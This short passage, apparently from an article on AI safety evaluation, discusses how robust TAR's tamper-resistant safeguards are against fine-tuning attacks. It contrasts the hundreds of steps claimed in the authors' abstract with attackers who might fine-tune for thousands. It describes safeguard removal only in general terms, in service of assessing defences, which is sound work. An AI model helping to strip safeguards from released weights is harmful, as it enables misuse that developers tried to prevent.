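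The tests also give a different result for TAR's later version. If someone now broke it with 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, Tamirisa and colleagues could fairly reply that their abstract claims resistance to only hundreds. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would still have to plan for attackers who fine-tune for longer.
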